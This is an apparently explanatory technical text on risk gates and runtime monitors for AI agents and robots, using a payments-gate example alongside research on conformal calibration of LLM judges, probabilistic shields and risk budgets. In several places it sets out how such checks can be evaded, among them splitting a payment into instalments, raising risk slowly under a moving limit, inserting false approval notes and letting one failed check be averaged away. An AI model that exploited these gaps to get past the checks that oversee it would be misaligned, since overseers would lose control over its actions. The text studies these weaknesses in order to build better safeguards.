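The calculations above took the loss probabilities as given. In practice, one source for them is a world model, a program that predicts what will happen after an action. Each future it simulates is called a rollout. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) runs many rollouts, calculates each one's robustness score for an STL rule, treats the negative of the score as the loss, and estimates the VaR or CVaR of those losses. This measures the risk of a whole rule, whereas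 other researchers put risk limits on individual terms inside the formula. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues used the method in a driving simulator to find the least risky of four neural networks for keeping a car in its lane.

Robots rarely have time for thousands of rollouts before each movement. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, instead consider 8 or 16 possible actions and roll each one forward by up to two seconds. Their world model predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than a picture, and a second network turns this prediction into probabilities of a collision, of getting stuck and of failing the task. In simulation, the share of collisions that the system failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. The paper states that the world model gives no safety guarantee. The model can only rank actions that a deterministic shield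 has already accepted.

A network can also learn to score risk without simulating outcomes. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to insulin dosing in simulated diabetic patients. Every three minutes, the network uses the last 24 minutes of history to score each possible dose, since two doses can carry very different risks at the same glucose reading. The controller rules out doses that score above 0.25. If every dose scores above 0.25, it gives the one with the lowest score, so it can still give a dose that exceeds the limit.

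In 98% of steps, the predicted score fell on the same side of the threshold as a score calculated afterwards from the patient's actual glucose response. Both scores used the same risk formula, so the test shows that the network predicts the formula's output well, but it doesn't show whether the formula measures medical danger. Liu and colleagues describe the score as the "likelihood or severity" of trouble and set the threshold by hand, so the score, like an LLM judge's, need not be a probability.

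*LEASH* (2026) uses a score that is even further from a measured probability. Its gates use a model to rate the safety of a robot's action from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer. The system scores an action before it starts, then pauses the robot just before a critical moment, such as opening its gripper to release a cup, and scores that step again. This second check would help any risk layer, because the first estimate may be out of date by then.

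### A Markov chain learned from traces

*ProbGuard*, the monitor with a learned Markov chain, sits between simulation and a bare score. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. Abstract the state. The monitor reduces everything it observes to a few true-or-false facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of facts is one state.
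2. Learn the chain. A program counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. The program can add one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that it does not treat something as impossible merely because no recorded run contains it.
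3. Query the chain. A model checker, a program that calculates properties of such chains, finds the probability of staying safe from the current state.
4. Compare with a threshold $\theta$. If the probability of staying safe is below $\theta$, the monitor intervenes. With a probability of 0.86 and a threshold of 0.9, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can respond by turning off the stove. A stricter version stops the agent altogether.

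The calculation in the third step rests on one equation. If $r(s)$ is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state $s$, then $r$ is 1 for unsafe states, 0 for states that cannot lead to one, and otherwise

$$r(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, r(s').$$

The risk $r(s)$ in the current state $s$ is the average of the risks at the next step, weighted by how likely each next state is. The probability of staying safe is $1 - r(s)$. The program can solve these equations in advance and store the answers, so the monitor only needs a quick lookup while the household robot is working.

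The researchers tested the method on seven driving scenarios in which a simulated car ended up breaking a traffic law or crashing. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

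The threshold that gave a warning of nearly 39 seconds also flagged every safe drive. A threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came a hundredth of a second before the violation, too late for any driver or brake to respond. The effect of the threshold also varied by scenario, and in the first two the warning time was the same at all three settings.

A threshold of 0.3 lets the car continue with a predicted 70% chance of a violation. Setting $\theta$ to 0.95 to impose a 5% chance constraint would have caused false alarms on every safe drive. In this experiment, the output worked better as a warning score that needed tuning than as a literal probability.

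The results of the household tests were also sensitive to the threshold. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping it whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also cut task completion to 10.4%. At a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 21.4% and 41.1%. Warning the agent worked better than stopping it at a different threshold. With warnings at 0.9, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of cases and completed 47.7% of tasks.

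Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. The researchers would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios to estimate the probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. A ten-point error would still be too large for the payments gate, because it is twice the gate's 5% allowance.

### Why tail estimates are fragile

The payments gate needs accurate estimates of rare events, which have the least evidence. Suppose it runs 1,000 independent rollouts of payment A. The worst 5% is only 50 rollouts, and only about 10 of those will contain a loss. Each loss adds $80 to the estimated CVaR. With 12 losses the estimate is $960 and the payment passes, but with 13 it is $1,040 and the payment fails.

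If the true loss probability is exactly 1%, chance alone will produce 13 or more losses about one time in five, and the gate will block an acceptable payment. A $4,000 payment with a 1.5% chance of loss has a true CVaR of $1,200 and should be blocked, but the gate will pass it about a quarter of the time.

A cautious designer would compare the limit with an upper bound on CVaR rather than with the estimate itself. Lindemann and colleagues give a bound that holds for any pattern of losses within a known range. For $N$ rollouts and a confidence of $1-\delta$, it adds the following margin to the estimate:

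$$\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{N\alpha}} \times (\text{largest possible loss} - \text{smallest possible loss}).$$

For the worst 5% of outcomes at 95% confidence, 1,000 rollouts give a margin of 0.64 of the range, or about $2,560 for payment A. This raises the upper bound to about $3,360, so the payment fails. Reducing the margin to $200, the gap between A's estimated risk and the limit, would take about 164,000 rollouts. The bound is loose here because it ignores that the loss is all or nothing. If 10 of the 1,000 rollouts contain a loss, a standard calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives an upper bound of roughly $1,350, which is still over the limit.

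Networks that predict the whole range of losses have a similar weakness. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) train one to estimate the quantiles of an agent's future cost, then average the highest ones to get CVaR. They prove that the error in CVaR is at most the network's typical quantile error divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. For the worst 5% ($\alpha = 0.05$), that limit is about 4.5 times the typical error, so a typical error of $100 could make the CVaR wrong by almost $450.

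More rollouts reduce these sampling errors, but they do not correct the model. If the world model gives payment A a 1% chance of loss when the real chance is 3%, a million rollouts will produce a precise estimate of $800, while the true CVaR is $2,400. *ProbGuard* has the same limitation. Its guarantees cover errors from having too few runs, but not errors from a set of states that leaves out something important. The chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the risk also depends on earlier events that the state does not record, the probabilities will be wrong no matter how many runs the program counts.

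Running a model more often therefore does not check it against reality. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends comparing the model's predicted costs and safety margins with those from a trusted reference, and checking whether the differences would change the chosen action. An error that puts payment B's CVaR at $4,000 instead of $5,400 would not change it, but one that shifts payment A's CVaR by $250 might. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds that no system can simulate every future, so it should keep the unlikely ones that could change the decision. If an important doubt remains before an irreversible action, the paper advises gathering more information, waiting or using a backup. For a payment, that could mean phoning the supplier.

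### Monitors that lean towards overestimating

Another response to uncertainty is to build it into the model. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, work with hidden Markov models, in which the monitor sees only noisy readings and must infer the true state. One of their examples is an aircraft that approaches a runway while its cameras track vehicles on the ground. An ordinary model of this kind has a single number for each transition probability. Theirs has an interval, such as 2% to 8%, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give:

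$$\text{risk}(\text{readings}) = \max_{H\ \text{within the intervals}} \text{risk}_H(\text{readings}).$$

If the true model lies within the intervals, this figure is at least as high as the risk that the true probabilities would give for the same readings. The intervals start almost as wide as possible and narrow as data arrive. States that the system rarely visits keep wide intervals, so the monitor rates unfamiliar situations as risky instead of relying on a few examples. The training method also identifies readings for which the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and collects more data around them.

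The same idea would change the decision on payment A. If the data were consistent with any loss probability between 0.5% and 2%, the gate would use 2%, calculate a CVaR of $1,600 and block the payment. If more data narrowed the interval to between 0.9% and 1.1%, the CVaR would be $880 and the payment would pass. Uncertainty about the loss probability would therefore lead to false blocks rather than misses.

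In a typical test, with one robot tracking another, monitors that used single-number probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while monitors that used intervals almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small, but in a test built around very rare situations, the single-number monitors sometimes rated highly dangerous traces as low-risk. Interval monitors need more computing. In one test, an interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for a single-number monitor.

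The results on the two largest tests were inconclusive. One did not finish within 12 hours, and on the other every method gave estimates far from the ideal. The interval monitors also noticeably underestimated risk in a smaller test, based on snakes and ladders, when the researchers withheld some of the game's variables. Intervals allow for uncertainty about the probabilities in a model, but not for a missing variable. For example, a payments model that does not record whether a supplier has just changed its bank details would combine safe and suspicious invoices in one state, and more data would only narrow the interval around their average.

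## How the risk limit is calibrated and spread over many actions

Calibration uses the scores the risk layer gave to past harmful actions to set a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. The risk model doesn't have to be right, and its output doesn't even have to be a probability. Ray applies a method of this sort, conformal risk control, to LLM judges.

In the payment example, the $1,000 limit on CVaR is the most risk the company will accept if the estimates are correct. Calibration would lower the threshold, regardless of that figure, until the gate missed few enough forged invoices. If the estimates were usually too low, the threshold might end up at $300.

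### Choosing the threshold

The method has five steps:

1. Collect $n$ labelled violations, which are past actions that people have confirmed were harmful.
2. Give each one a risk score.
3. Choose a target miss rate $\tau$ and calculate $k = \lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$, rounding down.
4. Set the threshold to the $k$-th lowest score. If $k$ is zero, block everything.
5. Block any new action that scores at or above the threshold.

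Suppose the company has 99 forged invoices and wants a miss rate of at most 5%, so $k = 5$. If the five lowest scores are 12, 31, 38, 44 and 52 out of 100, the threshold is 52, and the gate would have missed four of the 99 invoices.

This works because the next forged invoice, if it comes from the same source as the others, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking once it is added to the list. The gate misses it only if it scores below 52, which would put it in one of the lowest five places. The probability of that is 5 in 100, or in general $k/(n+1)$, which is never more than $\tau$. Tied scores can only reduce this probability.

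The same formula determines how much data the company needs. For $k$ to be at least 1,

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\tau} - 1.$$

With $k = 1$, the threshold is the lowest score on the list, so the gate misses none of the $n$ examples, but the certified miss rate is still no lower than $1/(n+1)$. A 5% target therefore needs 19 violations, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. If the gate catches 35 forgeries out of 35, the certified miss rate is 2.8%.

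The method doesn't use acceptable actions, so it doesn't limit the rate of false blocks. Ray calibrated several LLM judges to a 10% miss rate on 60 labelled tool calls. All of them met the target on average, but a judge barely better than chance did so by blocking every acceptable call. A larger model blocked 58% of the acceptable calls, and an even larger one blocked 3%.

### What the guarantee assumes and what it averages over

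The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) defines as the examples and the new case having the same joint probability in any order. This is a weaker condition than independence. In Ray's version, only the harmful actions have to be exchangeable, so a change in the company's ordinary payments would not affect the bound on misses.

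The company's files could easily fail to meet this condition, because they contain only the forgeries that somebody noticed. If the unnoticed ones look more ordinary and score lower, the threshold will be too high and the true miss rate will exceed 5%. Forgeries that the company's staff made for testing may also differ from those made by criminals.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average rather than for each kind of action. Suppose 90% of frauds are forged invoices and 10% are genuine invoices with altered bank details. A gate that misses 1% of the forgeries and 41% of the altered invoices has an overall miss rate of

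$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 41\% = 5\%.$$

Cairoli and colleagues make the same point about a car at a junction, which may turn left, turn right or go straight on. Accurate predictions for common manoeuvres can offset poor predictions for a rare one. They therefore calibrate separately for each manoeuvre, which gives a guarantee for every manoeuvre but requires enough examples of each. The company would need 19 examples of each kind of fraud to certify 5% for both.

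The 5% target is also an average over all possible samples. The company has only one sample, so its gate may miss more or less than 5% of future violations. With 19 independent examples, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. That score may happen to be high, and there is a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the gate will miss more than 10% of future violations. With 999 examples, the true miss rate would typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%.

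### How 23 judges fared

Ray tested the method on 23 LLM judges, using 132 instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Each judge saw only the instruction, without any history, and rated how likely the instruction was to violate a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrated on one half and measured the errors on the other.

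At a 5% target, the calibrated gate blocked everything for all 23 judges because there were too few attacks to calibrate on. A 5% target needs 19, and half of the 35 attacks is only 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have had the same result. Calibrating on all 35 would have been enough, but would have left no attacks for the test.

At a 10% target, 17 or 18 examples are enough to set the threshold, which is the lowest score among them. With the judge Gemma-2-9B, the gate missed 1% of attacks but falsely blocked 78% of ordinary requests. The small sample made the gate stricter than necessary, because a threshold at the lowest of 17 or 18 scores certifies a miss rate of a little over 5%, but tied scores probably explain more of the result. If every attack had received a different score, the gate would also have missed a little over 5% of the attacks in the other half. It missed far fewer,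 which suggests that several attacks shared the judge's lowest score. If so, more examples of the same kind would not have raised the threshold much.

Ray notes that the text of several low-scoring attacks did not show that they came from an attacker. A judge given only the text can't distinguish these from ordinary requests, however many examples it has. Results on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, also suggest that more data is not enough. At a 10% target, the eight judges tested falsely blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless tasks.

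### Dividing a budget between actions

A 5% miss rate offers little protection over a long task. If an attacker sends 50 forged invoices and the misses are independent, the gate will allow at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

The simplest solution is to set a budget for the whole task and divide it equally. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If the total budget is $\delta$ and the task has $H$ actions, each action can therefore have a miss rate of $\delta/H$. A 5% budget over 50 actions allows

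$$\frac{5\%}{50} = 0.1\%$$

per action, so the company needs at least 999 labelled violations. The bound holds whether or not the misses are independent.

If all 50 actions were harmful and the misses independent, the total risk would be 4.88%, so the equal split would use almost all of the budget. It wastes much more when harmful actions are rare, because Ray's proof allows for the case where every action is harmful. Suppose the company knows that at most 1% of its payments are forgeries. A miss rate of 10% would then keep the chance of paying any forgery to at most $50 \times 1\% \times 10\% = 5\%$, and nine labelled forgeries would be enough to certify that miss rate. However, an attacker could push the share of forgeries above 1% by sending more forged invoices.

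Ray also describes how to calibrate on whole sessions of work. Each session's score is the lowest score of any harmful action in it, since that is the action the gate is most likely to miss. A session without harmful actions gets an infinite score. The rest of the method is the same, so a 5% budget needs only 19 sessions, however many actions each contains.

People would have to find every harmful action in those sessions, and the sessions would have to be exchangeable with future ones. Sessions recorded without a gate may not be, because an agent can react to a block by trying something else, as some did in Ray's reruns with an active gate. If only 1% of sessions contain a harmful action, a system with no gate already meets a 5% budget, so the method will usually choose a threshold that allows everything. A 0.5% budget would be more useful, but it needs at least 199 sessions.

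### Keeping a running budget

Under an equal split, a harmless payment uses up its 0.1% share just as a dangerous one does. The alternative is to track how much risk the system has actually taken.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides risk over time in a shield for systems that learn by trial and error. The shield tracks the states of both the surroundings and the rule's automaton, so its risk estimates account for the relevant history. It also trains a backup policy that chooses actions solely to avoid breaking the rule. For each proposed action, the shield estimates the chance of ever breaking the rule if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If that chance is below the limit for that step, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

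The limits can differ from step to step, as long as they add up to no more than the total budget. For tasks with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest giving step $t$, counting from zero, a share of $6/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$. The first action then gets 61% of the budget and the fiftieth gets about 0.02%.

Under their theorem, the total risk stays within the budget if the limits add up correctly and the backup policy alone would also stay within it. The second condition seems too weak, because the backup's own risk counts against the same budget. Suppose the budget is 5%, the first move carries an unavoidable risk of 4%, and each of the next 49 actions passes its check with a risk just under 0.1%. The total would be about 8.6%. A designer should subtract the backup's initial risk from the budget before dividing up the rest.

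Goodall and Belardinelli describe the equal split as typically too conservative and suggest a running budget as a practical alternative. After each action, the shield subtracts only the risk that the action would break the rule immediately. Subtracting all its future risk would count the same danger again at later steps. If the budget is 5% and an action has a 1% immediate risk, the budget after a safe outcome is

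$$\frac{5\% - 1\%}{1 - 1\%} \approx 4.04\%.$$

The division accounts for the system having survived the step. A harmless action would leave the budget unchanged. The theorem covers limits chosen in advance, so it does not directly apply to this version.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) makes the remaining budget part of the state and lets the learner divide it among possible actions. The shield assigns each action at least the estimated minimum cost that would follow from it. If the average then exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget. In one of the paper's examples, the budget is 0.5 and the most rewarding option has an expected cost of 1. A conventional shield would forbid that option, but the best policy within the budget chooses it with probability 0.5. A company might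 reasonably object to a payments gate that made decisions at random in this way.

This budget limits the expected cost, not the probability of a violation, and later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps away counts for only 0.37 of an immediate one. RECREG's backup training counts all violations equally, whenever they happen. The bound in *PROSH* also has a margin of error:

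$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{budget} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Delta$ is the largest error in the learned estimates of minimum cost. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an error of just 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. That would make a budget of 0.05 meaningless if each violation cost 1. In practice the method did better than this worst case. On six simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report only occasional, small violations, and the method needed no model of the surroundings.

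### What probabilistic shields can guarantee

A logic monitor can enforce Rules 1 and 2 without ever interfering with an agent that follows them, but a shield that enforces a probability limit cannot always do the same. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which every shield that enforces the limit also interferes with some agent that already respects it.

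Their proof uses a small example, which also works with payments. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent will pay supplier A or supplier B. It can pay either one by a safe method or by a bad method that is certain to lose the money, and the limit on the chance of a loss is 50%. An agent that uses the bad method for only one supplier stays within the limit, but an agent that uses it for both always loses the money. When the agent proposes the bad method for supplier A, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done for supplier B. If the shield allows the bad method for both suppliers, it doesn't enforce the limit. If it blocks the method for either supplier, it interferes with an agent that uses it only for that supplier and is therefore within the limit.

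Some earlier probabilistic shields avoid the problem by giving up the guarantee. They block an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. A series of slightly risky actions can pass this test and still exceed the limit in total.

Heck and colleagues propose several alternatives. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not arise. It never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but it would allow both bad payments in the example. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations and enforces the limit, but in tests it was no more permissive than a classical shield, which allows only the safest actions.

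A better compromise is to build the shield from a log of past proposals. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the logged choices in order, calculates the worst risk that any agent could create if each choice were allowed, and allows the choice only if that risk is within the limit. In the example, it would allow the bad method for whichever supplier appeared first in the log. The shield can also add permissions based on new proposals, but only between runs. If it added them during a run, it would allow the bad method for whichever supplier the coin toss selected, and the agent could lose the money every time.

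In a simulated drone delivery task with a risk limit of 20% and an agent that ignored safety, a classical shield allowed 21% of the agent's choices. A shield built from logs allowed 66%, with a total risk of exactly 20%. One of the earlier designs without a guarantee allowed every choice, with a risk of 24%. With a limit of 1%, the shield built from logs allowed only 22%, so it was hardly better than the classical one.

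Heck and colleagues' guarantees require knowing the probability of every outcome of every action. When these probabilities are known, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield can enforce its limit from the start of training. Otherwise, it can estimate them by counting outcomes, or learn the risk directly by trial and error, with a guarantee only once learning has converged. Counting can require a very large amount of data, because the amount required in theory for each action in each state grows with $(H/\varepsilon)^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in its risk estimate. For 50 steps and an error of 0.1%, this factor alone is 2.5 billion.

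That is a worst-case figure, and the shield met its targets in almost all of the small simulated environments tested. But a company can't let its agent pay thousands of forged invoices to observe the results. Conformal calibration is more practical for a payments gate because it needs only labelled violations, not a model of how fraudsters behave.

### When conditions change

A calibrated threshold can stop working when new harmful actions differ from the ones used to calibrate it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for monitors calibrated in a simulator and then used on real machines. The method assumes a limit on how far real conditions can differ from simulated ones.

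One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the miss rate can rise by at most $\varepsilon$. A company that wants a miss rate of $\tau$ can therefore calibrate to $\tau - \varepsilon$, which needs more examples:

| Assumed shift | Violations needed to certify a 5% miss rate |
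|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 3% | 49 |
| 4% | 99 |
| 5% or more | No number is enough |

The equal split makes this problem much worse. When each of 50 actions has a limit of 0.1%, a shift of 0.1% is enough to remove the guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay at least 60 feet above the ground. They calibrated the monitor on flights with random altitude noise that had a standard deviation of 3 feet, then tested it on flights where the standard deviation was 3.5 feet. The monitor predicted a lower bound on the aircraft's safety margin, meant to hold on at least 80% of flights. The adjusted calibration met this target, but ordinary calibration did not. The adjustment assumed a shift of 14.2%, so a small increase in noise used up most of the 20% allowance for errors.

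The size of the shift is hard to know in advance. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from test flights under the new conditions, but a company facing a new kind of fraud may have no examples yet. Calibrating separately for each kind of fraud helps if only the mix changes, because each guarantee still holds when one kind becomes more common, but it doesn't help with a kind that is missing from the data.

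An attacker can also cause a shift deliberately, for instance by adding a false note of approval to an invoice. Ray considers an attacker who can change what the judge sees, within some limit, but not the action itself. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, the bound on the risk of the whole task becomes

$$\min(1,\; \delta + H\eta).$$

With a 5% budget, 50 actions and an $\eta$ of 1%, the bound rises from 5% to 55%. Calibrating each action to $\delta/H - \eta$ would restore the 5% bound, but $\delta/H$ is only 0.1% here, so $\eta$ would have to be smaller than that. Someone would also have to verify that $\eta$ stays below 0.1% for every change the attacker could make. Testing a few known attacks can show that $\eta$ is too large, but it can't rule out a larger $\eta$ under an untested attack.

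## How two verdicts become one decision

The gate executes an action only if both layers allow it. Engineers implementing this rule also have to decide which check runs first and what happens to an action that fails either one.

### The decision procedure

The gate starts with a proposed action, the monitor's current state, the information the risk layer needs, a risk limit and a fallback. It then follows these steps:

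1. Hold all other proposals until step 6 is complete.
2. Look up the state that the action would lead to. If that state is a violation, go to step 5.
3. Estimate the action's risk. If the estimate exceeds the limit or isn't ready in time, go to step 5.
4. If new events have arrived since step 2, check the rules again. If the action still passes, execute it, update the monitor's state and go to step 6. If not, continue to step 5.
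5. Carry out the fallback and update the monitor's state with its effects.
6. Log the proposal, the result of each check, the risk limit and the action that took effect.

The first step matters when two payments arrive together. If the company has already paid $9,000 today, two payments of $1,000 would each pass Rule 1 alone, but together they would break it. Step 4 checks the rules again because a risk estimate can take several seconds, and the company might revoke the agent's permission in that time. A missing estimate counts as a failure, since otherwise an attacker could get a payment through by overloading the risk layer.

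The log should let someone else repeat the decision. *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) describes an investment gate that uses a language model to extract scores from news. Its log includes the source documents, the scores, the resulting risk limit, the final investments and whether the gate intervened. The researchers also turned off random sampling in the model so that the same news should produce the same scores.

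The order of the two checks doesn't affect which actions pass, but it does affect how long the gate takes. If the monitor takes a millisecond and the risk estimate takes two seconds, running the monitor first saves time as long as it blocks at least about one proposal in 2,000. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) uses this order for software agents. Fixed rules settle most decisions, and only cases that need more judgement go to classifiers and a language model with a limited budget. This makes it harder for an attacker to use up the budget with actions that the rules forbid. However, if a rule can approve an action outright, that action skips the later checks, and the gate no longer requires both verdicts.

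### Why adding the scores gives a different result

Combining the two results into one score can allow a payment that fails one of the checks. Suppose a gate scores a broken rule as 1 and an unbroken one as 0, divides the estimated CVaR by the $1,000 limit, and blocks a payment if the average of the two numbers is at least 1. A $50 payment after revocation breaks a rule but has a CVaR of only $20, so its average is 0.51. A payment that breaks no rule but has a CVaR of $1,500 averages 0.75. The gate allows both payments because their averages are below 1.

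Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would block both payments, because either failure alone would reach it. Averaging would then have the same effect as applying two vetoes. This fix doesn't work when every score is a matter of degree, because a cut-off low enough for one serious problem to reach alone would also block actions with several minor problems.

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, encountered this problem with a gate for household robots. A language model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity ($s_a$), for mentioning things that don't exist ($s_h$, for "hallucination") and for contradicting the robot's map ($s_c$). The gate combines the scores as

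$$R = 0.3\,s_a + 0.4\,s_h + 0.3\,s_c.$$

The robot carries out the instruction if $R$ is at most 0.3, asks for clarification if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and refuses if it is above 0.7. An instruction to go to a piano that doesn't exist might score 0.9 for hallucination and zero for the rest. Its total would be 0.36, so the robot would ask for clarification instead of refusing. A contradictory instruction, such as a request to visit the fridge in a bedroom that has none, could score 1 for conflict and still total 0.3, so the robot would carry it out.

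The gate therefore checks each score against a hard ceiling before it checks the total. It refuses any instruction with a hallucination score above 0.8 or a conflict score above 0.85, and asks for clarification if the ambiguity score is above 0.4. These ceilings handle both examples, but an instruction with a hallucination score of 0.7 and no other problem still passes every ceiling and totals 0.28, so the robot carries it out.

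In tests, the gate rejected 97% of contradictory instructions, compared with 87% for a planner that used the same language model and tools without a gate. But it rejected only 83% of instructions involving things that don't exist, compared with the planner's 93%. The tests didn't compare versions with and without the ceilings. A ceiling can stop a high score from being averaged away, but it can't help if the language model, which produces all three scores, gives a score that is too low.

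### What requiring both verdicts proves

*AuthGuard-R* proves that two sound gates together enforce both of their properties throughout a run. The theorem covers conditions on one action in the current state, but a temporal rule depends on the whole history. The theorem applies to such a rule once the state includes the monitor's state machine. Rule 2 then becomes the condition that the next action must not lead to the Violated state.

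The result is weaker when one layer is only probabilistic. Let $\alpha_i$ be the largest possible probability that the $i$-th action is harmful and the risk layer allows it. If the monitor is sound, the union bound gives

$$P(\text{no broken rule and no harmful action}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i.$$

The rules hold with certainty, so all the uncertainty comes from the risk layer. If every $\alpha_i$ is 5%, the bound falls to zero after 20 actions and no longer guarantees anything about harm, although the monitor still enforces both rules. The monitor may also block some harmful actions that the risk layer misses, but the bound does not count them.

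The original theorem does apply in full to one property of the risk layer: every executed payment had an estimated CVaR of at most $1,000. This is certain if the program works correctly, but it concerns only the estimates, not the company's losses.

### Replacing an action instead of blocking it

Some gates replace a forbidden action with the most similar permitted one. This works best for quantities that can vary smoothly, such as the share of a portfolio in each investment. Two finance systems are examples from outside robotics.

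Zarei and colleagues' system divides money between cash and nine funds, each covering one sector of the US stock market. A learned program proposes the division. A language model scores the day's news for problems such as economic stress, and fixed formulas turn these scores into a set of bad outcomes for the nine funds. The system determines the size of this set by conformal calibration on the previous two years, with a target of 90% coverage of actual outcomes. The gate then calculates the proposed portfolio's worst loss within the set.

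If this loss is within the limit, the gate executes the proposal unchanged. If not, the gate finds the portfolio closest to the proposal that meets the loss limit as well as limits on trading and volatility. The volatility limit applies only during this replacement step, so a proposal that passes the loss check could still exceed it. A gate that required both verdicts would check both limits for every proposal.

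In tests on data from 2019 to 2023, the learned program without a gate broke the loss limit on about 4% of days and returned an average of 12.7% a year. The gate reduced violations to zero and the return to 11.7%. A version that recalculated the portfolio every day, even when the proposal was acceptable, also had no violations but returned only 10.9%. Leaving acceptable proposals alone therefore avoided nearly half of the drop in return caused by daily recalculation.

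The researchers counted violations using the same limit that the gate enforces, which makes the result of zero violations less impressive. Holding equal amounts of the nine funds also produced no violations and returned about 12%. The limit can also move, because it is never less than 1.03 times the calculated loss of the previous day's portfolio. A program could therefore increase its risk by 3% a day without triggering the gate, which would double the risk in 24 trading days.

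Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, applies the same idea to hedging, or making trades that offset possible losses on other investments. A program trained to keep CVaR low proposes each trade, and a deterministic layer replaces it with the closest trade that meets fixed limits, such as how quickly positions may change. CVaR affects what the program learns to propose, but only the fixed limits can veto a trade. The system logs which limits affected the trade and by how much the trade had to exceed any of them. The safety guarantee holds only when that excess is zero. Zhang tested the system only in simulated markets.

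Replacement is harder to apply to payments because a supplier is either genuine or fraudulent, with no intermediate option for the gate to choose. The gate could reduce the amount instead. For payment B, the $9,000 invoice with a 3% chance of total loss, the largest payment within the CVaR limit is about $1,667. But the agent could then pay the invoice in six instalments of $1,500, each with a CVaR of $900, and the company would lose the full $9,000 if the invoice was forged. To prevent this, the risk layer would have to include earlier payments on the same invoice in each new estimate.

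### Switching to a stricter mode

A gate can also use a monitor's result to decide how strict the risk layer should be. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses two filters to adjust a car's planned movements. The relaxed filter treats the measured positions of pedestrians as exact. The conservative filter allows for measurement errors by sampling many possible positions and limiting CVaR, which takes more computation.

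At each step, a monitor checks whether the car is keeping a required safety margin. If too many of the last five steps fail this test, the car switches to the conservative filter. Each step that passes adds at least 1 unit of safety, and each step that fails removes at most 3.8. Earlier gains shrink slightly over time, so the worst case is four passes followed by a failure. The four gains then total about 3.8, just enough to offset the loss. A car that starts the five steps in a safe state and fails the test at no more than one of them is therefore still in a safe state at the end.

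The hardest simulations had three pedestrians whose measured positions could be wrong by up to five metres in each direction:

| Method | Runs that kept a safe distance | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed filter only | 67% | 22 ms |
| Conservative filter only | 98% | 56 ms |
| Switching between them | 94–96% | 24–26 ms |

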